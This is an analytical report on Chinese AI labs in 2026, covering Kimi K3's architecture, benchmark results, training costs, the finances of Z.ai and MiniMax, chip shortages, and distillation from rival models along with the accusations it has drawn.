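A fixed-size grid can't return every detail of a long text exactly, so K3 uses KDA in only 69 of its 93 layers and keeps DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention in the other 24. By codepointer's figures, a text of a million tokens takes up about 28 gigabytes of memory, compared with 107 if all 93 layers used DeepSeek's method. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, the mixed design needs more memory than DeepSeek's method alone, because the grids take up the same space however short the text is.

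Moonshot first tried KDA in 2025 on a model with 48 billion parameters. *Kimi Linear*, its paper on that model, reported better results than full attention on both short and long texts. KDA extends Gated DeltaNet, an academic method from late 2024. Alibaba's Qwen models use a related design.

### Attention Residuals

In a standard network, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the next layer reads that total. Every output has the same weight, so by the ninetieth layer the work of any early layer is a small part of the sum. Attention Residuals let each layer choose which earlier outputs to use:

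input to a layer = *w*<sub>1</sub> × output 1 + *w*<sub>2</sub> × output 2 + …

The weights add up to 1 and differ from token to token. The layer computes them by comparing each earlier output with a query it learns in training. Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals* that these queries start at zero, so training begins with equal weights.

Keeping every layer's output takes a lot of memory in a large training run. K3 uses a version that needs less: it adds outputs as usual within a block of 12 layers, and later layers draw selectively on the totals for whole blocks. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this block version matched a standard model while using 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Moonshot also trained a 48-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens and found improvements on every task it tested (Chen, Zhang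 and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Residuals*).

Other developers have since tried the method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses the block version with smaller blocks. But *DepthBench* (2026), which compared networks of 16 to 32 layers, found that the block version stopped benefiting from added depth. This may be because the number of blocks stayed at eight, so each block had to cover more layers. K3 also has eight blocks, which cover 93 layers.

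Moonshot puts K3's total efficiency gain over K2 at about 2.5 times, including better data and training methods as well as the new design. A 20% saving in compute is a gain of 1.25 times, so if the gains multiply, everything else contributed a factor of 2. Part of that came from using a smaller share of the experts, 16 of 896 for each token. DeepSeek's method of balancing load across experts makes adjustments of a fixed size, and with so many experts it either adjusts too slowly or overshoots. Moonshot calculates the right adjustment from the distribution of scores.

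### What the tests showed

Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 35 tests that don't involve images. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 of the 34 tests where both models have scores, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 13 of 33. Moonshot wrote that K3's overall performance was behind that of both models.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reached the same ranking. On its index, K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but three times as much as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and needed almost an hour per task.

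| Test | Source | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| Web page design, rating from users' votes | Arena | 1679 | 1631 | 1618 |
| Long programming projects (SWE-Marathon) | Moonshot AI | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Moonshot AI | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | Moonshot AI | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
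| Research-level physics (CritPt) | Moonshot AI | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

Fable 5's SWE-Marathon score may be too low, because 35% of its attempts fell back to another model. The ratings for web pages had the most influence on public opinion. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on Arena's rankings, which are based on people's choices between two answers. These rankings are good evidence that K3 makes attractive web pages, but weak evidence of how well it does harder work.

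Moonshot's list of tests included none devoted to advanced mathematics or hacking, and none that measured how often K3 makes up facts. Outside testers found K3 weaker in mathematics and hacking. In Epoch AI's test, it solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems written by expert mathematicians. Some OpenAI and Anthropic models solve close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

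K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working attacks on a web browser, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that K3 completed a longer attack scenario once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help from them.

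K3's results on factual questions are more mixed. It answered 46% of Artificial Analysis' questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6. But when it didn't know the answer, it guessed 51% of the time, up from K2.6's 39%. These changes nearly cancel out, so the share of all questions answered incorrectly rose only from 26% to 28%.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released its parameters in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Comparing the two models therefore shows what post-training can add to the same base model. The scores below are from Artificial Analysis, as reported in Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

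| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 13% | 67% |
| Hacking and software security (Cyber Index) | 41% | 64% |
| Office automation (AutomationBench-AA) | 58% | 73% |
| Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 47% | 52% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 59% | 61% |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 23% | 25% |

The extra training greatly improved K3's performance on long tasks with software tools but barely changed its science results. On Terminal-Bench Science, Moonshot's own comparison puts K3.1 Pro far behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its hacking score also rose, although Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before the release (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). General programming practice may have been enough to raise the score.

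The first row also casts doubt on K3's original results. K3 had tied with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which had become too easy to separate the models. On the harder version 4.0, K3 scored 13%, while Fable 5.1, released later, scored 58%.

In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index, 11 points more than K3 on the same tests and 3 fewer than Opus 5.5. Days later, it scored 46 on version 5 of the index, 12 points behind Opus 5.5. Even so, it is the strongest open-weight model. At $2 and $10 per million tokens, it costs a third less than K3.

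### The cost of K3 and Moonshot's funding

Moonshot's launch post and model card give neither a training cost nor the amount of training text, but the rule of six operations per active parameter and token allows a rough estimate. K2 learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro from 33 trillion. If K3's total lay between those two, its pretraining took:

6 × 104 billion × 15.5 to 33 trillion ≈ 1.0 to 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

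That would cost about $16 million to $33 million at the speed and price per chip-hour of DeepSeek's V3. The upper figure is a fifteenth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run. Post-training would add to the total, perhaps by a lot. The newsletter genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, describes nine specialised teacher models that Moonshot trained and then combined into K3, and 51.2 million simulated computers it created for training and testing.

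Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, a third of what DeepSeek raised. That would pay for about ten weeks of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate of spending. It is also more than 200 times the estimated cost of K3's pretraining, so the cost of a final run did not limit Moonshot. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* cites a Bloomberg report that the company told investors after K3's success that it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months.

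### Too few chips for its customers

Within days of launching Kimi K3, one of the world's best models, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough compute to serve them. Existing customers complained of slow responses and dropped connections.

A limited supply of chips is easier to work around in training than in serving customers. A lab with half as many chips can run the same training job for twice as long, and nobody outside notices. Customers won't wait twice as long for every answer, so a company needs enough chips to serve them at its busiest hour.

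K3 is especially demanding to serve. Its parameters fill about 1.5 terabytes even in compressed form, so just holding one copy would take 19 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 chips with fast links. After loading the parameters, a group of 64 H100s would have about 3.6 terabytes left, enough for roughly 130 simultaneous conversations of a million tokens each, compared with only 34 without KDA. Most conversations are far shorter, but an agent that works for an hour takes up its share of the memory the whole time.

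K3 also needs more computation for each answer than early reviewers assumed. They estimated that it used about 50 billion parameters per token, half the true number. K3 does 3.3 times as much arithmetic per token as K2, which may explain most of the price increase from $4 to $15.

The shortage also threatens an advantage Chinese labs have had in training. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, points out that they had fewer customers than American labs and could therefore use a larger share of their chips for research. When a model becomes popular, they have to choose between research and serving customers. OpenAI and Anthropic face the same choice, but each has at least a million H100-equivalents to divide.

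Publishing the parameters eases the chip shortage, because cloud companies can then run K3 on their own chips. But those companies collect much of the revenue that Moonshot could have spent on its next model. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, thinks the shortage is one reason Chinese labs publish their models. If he is right, American export controls, which were meant to hold back Chinese models, have helped to spread them.

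### Efficiency or scale

Lambert makes a good case that Chinese labs get more out of their money. Moonshot came close to Anthropic and OpenAI with far less money, while Google and Meta, two of the richest companies in the world, had weaker models when K3 appeared. Lambert doesn't put Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released the same month, in the same class as K3. He also thinks catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method, which would account for part of the difference. People disagree about how much distillation from Claude contributed to K3, but neither Lambert nor Mowshowitz thinks it explains most of the result.

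Mowshowitz attributes many of K3's gains to its size. After allowing for some overperformance on benchmarks, he isn't sure that K3 is better than expected for any new Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In a preliminary calculation, K3's score on Epoch AI's index of general capability fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Moonshot also considers size important. Its technical report, as summarised by genaiassembling, argues that open-weight developers had improved post-training but kept their base models at around a trillion parameters, and would fall further behind unless they also scaled up pretraining.

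If Moonshot's claim of a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency is right, extra compute contributed more to K3 than efficiency did. K3's pretraining took between 3.3 and 6.9 times as many operations as K2's, depending on the amount of text, which amounts to between 1.7 and 2.8 doublings of compute. The efficiency gain is equivalent to another 1.3 doublings. Together, these gains are equivalent to training K2 with 8 to 17 times as much compute. A 2.5-fold efficiency gain is not unusual for the year between the two models, since many policy papers assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. Moonshot's figure may understate the gain by leaving out some of the progress in post-training.

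Moonshot's methods made a model of K3's size affordable, but it still had to build the larger model, so K3 doesn't show that a lab can stay near the frontier on efficiency alone. The uneven gains of K3.1 Pro suggest that more post-training can't fully replace a better base model, at least in science. Mowshowitz doesn't expect Moonshot to be able to make another jump in size for a while. Moonshot can afford a successor with five times K3's pretraining compute, which would cost perhaps $80 million to $170 million at the same prices. Getting the chips will be harder, and the American rule of November 2026 on rented compute may delay Kimi K4.

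## Z.ai, MiniMax and the large Chinese internet companies: who pays for development

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish no accounts, but their Chinese rivals Z.ai and MiniMax have had to since January 2026, when they listed in Hong Kong a day apart. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. MiniMax is best known for a video generator and a companion app. Investors fund nearly all development at both companies.

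### The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax

The table's figures are in millions of dollars and come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026) for the same period. Z.ai reports in yuan, converted here at 7.2 to the dollar for 2025 and 6.72 for 2026. The adjusted loss leaves out share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the book value of investors' shares. The changes in book value made up over 60% of MiniMax's official loss in early 2025.

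| | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 27 | 142 | 30 | 117 |
| Gross profit | 13 | 37 | 4 | 21 |
| Research and development | 221 | 317 | 124 | 297 |
| Adjusted loss | 243 | 292 | 139 | 293 |

In the first half of 2026, gross profit, which is what a company keeps after paying to serve its customers, would have covered 12% of Z.ai's research and development spending and 7% of MiniMax's. Together they spent $614 million on research and development, including salaries. That is about a tenth of what Anthropic spent in the same six months on compute for purposes other than serving paying customers.

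Most of the research money goes on compute. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development, including 1.15 billion on compute fees, according to the broker GF Securities (2026) in *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界*. MiniMax says its research costs grew mainly because it rented cloud computers for training.

MiniMax's research spending grew 2.4-fold in a year, the same rate as the cost of frontier training runs. Z.ai's grew by only a third in yuan, yet its best model rose from 32 to 60 on the Intelligence Index in about eleven months. In August 2026 it was about three points behind the best Claude model. The last step was cheap because GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with one month of additional reinforcement learning on long tasks. It completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own programming test. Z.ai thinks the base model limits how much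 this method can achieve, and it is already training a larger one.

Investors have given Z.ai and MiniMax large sums. Z.ai's listing raised about HK$5 billion ($640 million), 70% of it intended for model research, according to Caixin (2025). In July 2026 Z.ai sold another 4% of its shares for HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion). It raised about $5 billion more in September from shares and convertible bonds, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026). It also planned to raise 15 billion yuan in a Shanghai listing, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). MiniMax raised about $2 billion in July.

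### How much of the research compute goes into released models

Denain and Wu used the two listing documents to compare spending on final training runs with spending on all research compute. They took a year of research compute spending at each company and priced the final runs of the models it released in the year beginning one quarter later, since a company pays for a model some months before releasing it. They priced each run as follows:

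cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations an H800 can perform per second. Denain and Wu didn't know the utilisation or the rental price, so they ran 50,000 simulations, drawing mostly from 15% to 35% for pretraining utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for rental. Using the 16-bit peak speed, the formula gives $4 million for pretraining DeepSeek's V3 at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, but $18 million at 15% and $3.00. Estimates for reinforcement learning are even less certain. Denain and Wu give utilisation during reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix.

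The first two columns below are their central estimates, and the last two follow from them.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Other research per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |

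A lab that follows others should be able to spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs, because it can skip experiments that failed elsewhere and put the savings into a larger run. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which would be another way to save on research.

Z.ai fits the prediction less well, and its true share is probably even lower than 12.3%. The $216 million covers only compute that Z.ai bought as a service, not research on equipment it owned or leased.

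MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. MiniMax's share would be roughly 16% at the low end and almost half at the high end. Without any of the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2% (interval 6.4% to 23.5%), practically the same as Z.ai's. That comparison is slightly unfair to MiniMax because it removes the final runs of the video models but keeps the research that led to them.

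Even exact figures for three companies would not settle the question, because two followers are too few to separate the benefit of following from other effects. A fast-growing company pays today for experiments that will go into next year's larger model, which lowers its share whether it leads or follows. The share also depends on whether a company releases many small models or a single large one.

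More recent figures also suggest that final training runs are a small part of total development spending, at least at Z.ai. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, uses 18 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its pretraining would have cost about $5 million, assuming the same computing speed and price as for DeepSeek's V3. That is less than 2% of Z.ai's research and development spending in the preceding six months.

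### Why revenue is so low

Huxiu's August estimate of about $2 billion in combined annualised revenue for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot was based partly on market rumours. A week later, Z.ai alone reported annualised revenue of $1.6 billion for August, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). That would leave about $400 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together, which seems too little for such popular services, so the combined total was probably higher. Even $5 billion would be a twentieth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

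Z.ai's own figure of $1.6 billion in annualised revenue also needs some caution, because it is calculated by scaling up a short recent period to a full year. It implies revenue of $133 million a month, almost as much as Z.ai earned in the first half of 2026. Sales are growing fast, since use of its platform rose more than 40-fold between January and August, but one good month is weak evidence of what Z.ai will earn over the next year.

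The Chinese market for AI services is small. Z.ai had revenue of 310 million yuan in 2024, according to GF Securities, and 6.6% of the market, according to its own listing document. These figures imply revenue of about 4.7 billion yuan ($650 million) for all developers in China combined. The market has grown since then, but Huxiu found that all of Alibaba's AI cloud products, including other developers' models running on its computers, had annualised revenue of only about $7.3 billion in mid-2026.

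The start-ups therefore seek revenue abroad. MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* describes how hard it is to earn much from consumers abroad, and reports that the average customer of MiniMax's companion app spent $5 in the first nine months of 2025. Since then MiniMax has shifted towards selling its models to developers and businesses, who now supply 63% of its revenue.

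Competition keeps prices down. According to The Standard, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices in the summer of 2026. Z.ai is a partial exception. Its average price per token doubled between January and August while use rose sharply, so customers will pay more for a model that can finish a long programming task. Even with the higher prices, Z.ai's gross margin on its online services was only 25%, up from slightly below zero a year earlier.

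Z.ai and Moonshot are also trying to get a share of the revenue that cloud companies earn from their open-weight models. Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, with conditions meant to bring in revenue from commercial use. Z.ai has signed revenue-sharing agreements with several Chinese and foreign cloud companies that offer its models, and it expected the first payments to count from October.

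### State money

The Chinese state supports these companies as an investor and customer, but their accounts give little sign that it pays for much of their research. ChinaTalk calls Z.ai a favourite of state funds because of its ties to Tsinghua, and found that MiniMax had sought less government money. Companies usually record government grants as other income, and Z.ai's other income in the first half of 2026 totalled 41 million yuan, much of it bank interest. Even if all of it had come from the government, it would have covered 2% of Z.ai's research and development spending.

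Public customers used to supply a larger share of Z.ai's revenue. In the first nine months of 2025, telecoms companies, most of them state-owned, and other public bodies supplied 43% of its revenue from models installed on customers' own computers. These installations made up about three-quarters of Z.ai's revenue that year, so the public sector supplied roughly a third of the total. By the first half of 2026, installations had fallen to 13.5% of revenue. If the mix of customers stayed the same, the public sector's share of total revenue had fallen to about 6%.

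State support can also take forms that the accounts don't show separately, such as cheap loans or subsidised data centres. Z.ai's bank loans, mostly unsecured, more than tripled in six months to 2.2 billion yuan ($330 million), although the company was losing money. Official encouragement may have helped it borrow, but its rising share price may also have reassured the banks. Either way, the loans are small compared with the $9 billion that Z.ai raised from investors that July and September.

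### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

Large internet companies also fund their smaller competitors. Tencent owns shares in Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek, and Alibaba has invested in MiniMax. The internet companies spend far more than this on their own data centres, which they pay for with money from their shopping, games and advertising businesses.

Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2025, and Tencent's capital spending in 2025 was about 79 billion. Huxiu reported that the two companies together invested about 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) in AI in the second quarter of 2026. ByteDance does not publish its accounts, but it reportedly spent about 150 billion yuan in 2025 and planned at the end of that year to spend 160 billion in 2026.

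Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent a combined $400 billion or so on capital investment in 2025, about eight times as much as the three Chinese companies. Early in 2026 the American companies planned to spend about $650 billion for the year. The Chinese companies were spending about a seventh as much in 2026, based on second-quarter spending and, for ByteDance, its planned rate. These totals include warehouses and offices as well as chips, and both groups rent much of their computing capacity to other companies. Still, the gap between the two groups is much narrower than the gap between Z.ai and Anthropic.

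Spending at this rate strains even Alibaba. It announced plans to raise HK$80 billion ($10 billion) for AI by selling new shares, its first such sale since listing in Hong Kong. The amount is more than half of what it and Tencent invested in AI in the second quarter.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had no models in the top six when version 5 of the Intelligence Index appeared in October. Every open-weight model from Alibaba and Tencent also ranked below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba and ByteDance keep some of their best models closed, and one of those could have scored a few points more than K3.1 Pro, but no more than the 50 points that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored.

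Alibaba fell behind Moonshot for reasons other than a late start or small models. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, recalled that Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, in September 2025. DeepSeek's first model of that size came seven months later. Huxiu reports that ByteDance is considering models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and that its managers have told staff the company does not distil other companies' models.

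### Whether money or chips is the tighter limit

After Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, demand rose tenfold and used up almost all of the company's spare computing capacity within the week, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元*. Z.ai temporarily stopped selling its main programming subscription. By September, after the latest fundraising, its managers told analysts that compute was no longer the main short-term limit on revenue. They raised their year-end target for annualised revenue from $2.4 billion to $3 billion.

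A lack of money had evidently been part of the reason Z.ai was short of compute, because it got more compute once it had more money. Z.ai rents most of its compute, and its prepayments, mainly for computing services, grew more than tenfold in the first half of 2026, to 1.2 billion yuan. Suppliers who can demand so much in advance probably don't have enough chips to meet demand. Z.ai also serves users from a cluster of over 100,000 Chinese-made chips, which American export controls do not stop it from buying.

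Analysts have criticised Z.ai for relying on post-training and keeping its models fairly small. Its founder, Tang Jie, replied that Chinese developers have about 30 to 50 trillion tokens of training data, and that adding parameters brings little benefit while compute is limited (吕, 2026, *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*). He said this seven weeks after Z.ai had raised $4 billion, so the company was short of chips, or of time to install them, rather than money.

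Z.ai's managers argued for spending much more. In their example, 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) would buy about 100,000 H100-equivalents, assuming they measured computing speed with 16-bit numbers. Z.ai would use 40% for research and 60% to serve customers, who would pay 40 billion yuan a year. They said that with only 10 billion yuan, Z.ai could neither meet demand nor train its next models properly.

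The example makes the investment look safer than it is because it assumes that every chip serving customers is always busy and that everyone pays full price. Each H100-equivalent would then earn about $11 an hour, around twice the most Anthropic could have been paying SpaceX under their first agreement. The managers also quoted a possible gross margin of 80%, more than three times what Z.ai achieved in the first half. But they are right that a larger company can spread the fixed cost of research over more sales.

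MiniMax has less money than Z.ai but does not immediately need more. It held $1.3 billion at the end of June and raised $2 billion in July, enough to cover its losses for more than five years at the current rate. A company in such a fast-moving field would probably not hold that much if it could easily turn the money into a better model.

Since the summer of 2026, chips have probably limited the best-funded start-ups more than money has, at least in training. Money could suddenly become the tighter limit again. Z.ai's shares fell by three-quarters between late June and mid-September, and Huxiu calculated that investors were already paying more per dollar of revenue for Chinese start-ups than for OpenAI or Anthropic. If share prices fall further before revenue catches up, the start-ups will struggle to pay for the chips that become available.

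The large companies have long been limited more by the supply of chips than by money. In November 2025 Tencent told investors it would spend less that year than planned because AI chips were in short supply. Its capital spending doubled in the second quarter of 2026, and its executives said they could rent out the equipment if Tencent did not need it. Alibaba's share sale is the best evidence that money is starting to limit the large companies too, but a company that can raise $10 billion in one sale can pay for any training run on public record many times over.

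## Learning from rivals' models: distillation and the efforts to stop it

A lab that has money but is short of chips can buy output from models running on other companies' chips and use it to train its own. Claude Opus 4.7 costs $25 per million output tokens, which is enough for about a hundred long worked solutions. Nathan Lambert, who trains open-weight models, called distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026).

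The leading labs' terms of use forbid customers from training competing models this way, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. Anthropic and the American government accuse Chinese labs of doing it and say that much of those labs' progress depends on it. Anthropic has published detailed counts of the copying, but outsiders cannot directly measure how much it helped the Chinese models.

### How one model teaches another

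In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a student model learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

Here *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for token *w*, and *q*(*w*) is the student's. If the teacher gives "closed" a probability of 60% and "open" 30%, the student learns both numbers. A customer of Claude or GPT normally sees only the word the model wrote. If that word is "closed", the sum shrinks to one term, −log *q*("closed"), and the student needs many more examples to learn that "open" was also likely. Lambert therefore prefers to call such text synthetic data.

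A model trained on another model's output often learns more when that output includes reasoning as well as final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the output of small or mid-sized GPT, Claude and Gemini models. When trained only on questions and final answers, the Llama model solved 3% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics. With the reasoning included, it solved 52% to 55%. On a harder test the reasoning helped much less, raising the score from 11% to between 12% and 16%. The model had solved only about 1% of either test before training, so part of the large gain on GSM8K probably came from learning to write out a solution at all.

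A teacher model can also grade the student's own attempts, with the grades serving as rewards in reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training on grades from GPT-5.2 raised a small Qwen model's score from 24% to 63% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Grading with detailed criteria raised it to 65%. On the three tests outside mathematics, neither method changed the score by more than 2 points. The experiment started with the student's long reasoning switched off, so the training may partly have brought out an ability it already had.

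### What copying saves and what it leaves out

DeepSeek used distillation to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller Qwen models, with the results below, as collected by Epoch AI.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
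| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning alone on the 32-billion-parameter model, which then reached only 47% on AIME. Distillation from a stronger model worked much better for a model of that size, but the smallest distilled models lacked most of R1's abilities.

Epoch AI found that the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models would to reach the same GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude less on an easier mathematics test. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold across a broad range of abilities but does not close it. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, so even a modest collection of answers can be valuable.

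*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies tasks closer to the long ones that labs now care about. It let a student model consult a closed model while working, then tested the student without help. The student scored 59.8 with the full method, 55.4 when it simply imitated the closed model's responses, and 52.1 when it learned only from its own unaided successes. The closed model's help therefore added 7.7 points, and imitation alone produced less than half of that gain.

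Distillation can also make a student model worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students' scores before and after distillation, which earlier work had not done, and found that most had become worse at mathematics. One possible reason is that the teacher's reasoning was poorer than the data the student had already learned from. If so, a trailing lab should gain less from distillation as its own models and data improve.

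Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, writes that labs mainly use a rival's answers early in post-training, to get the student model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. The large gains then come from reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. A student trained only on a rival's successful attempts gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Generating the student's attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and the lab also needs tasks and reliable automatic graders. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says that the result depends partly on how much compute is available to train the student.

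### Accusations from OpenAI, Anthropic and the American government

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation after R1 appeared in early 2025, saying DeepSeek had extracted reasoning that OpenAI's models normally hide. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been targets, according to Lawfare, and Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed Chinese companies.

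Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. The table combines figures from two of its reports, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An exchange is one request and Claude's response.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
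| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million. The report also accuses SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a reselling service to collect them. Anthropic says the labs usually reached Claude through resellers with large numbers of fake accounts. It also says DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept responses for training.

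Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, request data and details that matched employees' public profiles. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, but the counts are at least consistent with each other. In June, Anthropic told two senators that it had linked 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have needed to average at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports.

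Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February figures, which gives 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At the same length per exchange, the September total would be roughly 2 trillion to 5 trillion tokens, at least a hundred times the 20 billion tokens of example answers his team used for its Olmo 3 model. The amount useful for training would have been much smaller, because long programming sessions repeat the same text in every request and Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

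Moonshot's share would be 230 billion to 575 billion tokens. Even if Claude had generated all of them and Moonshot had paid Opus 4.7's full price, the tokens would have cost $6 million to $14 million, less than the estimated cost of pretraining Kimi K3.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

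Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that the agencies also said distillation let DeepSeek understate the cost of training V3, which it put at $5.6 million. This claim is hard to reconcile with the figure, which is nearly all for pretraining. Distillation could have lowered V3's other development costs, but the figure leaves those out.

### What China and the companies replied

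DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, according to Babu, in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. After the September advisory, China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The commerce ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

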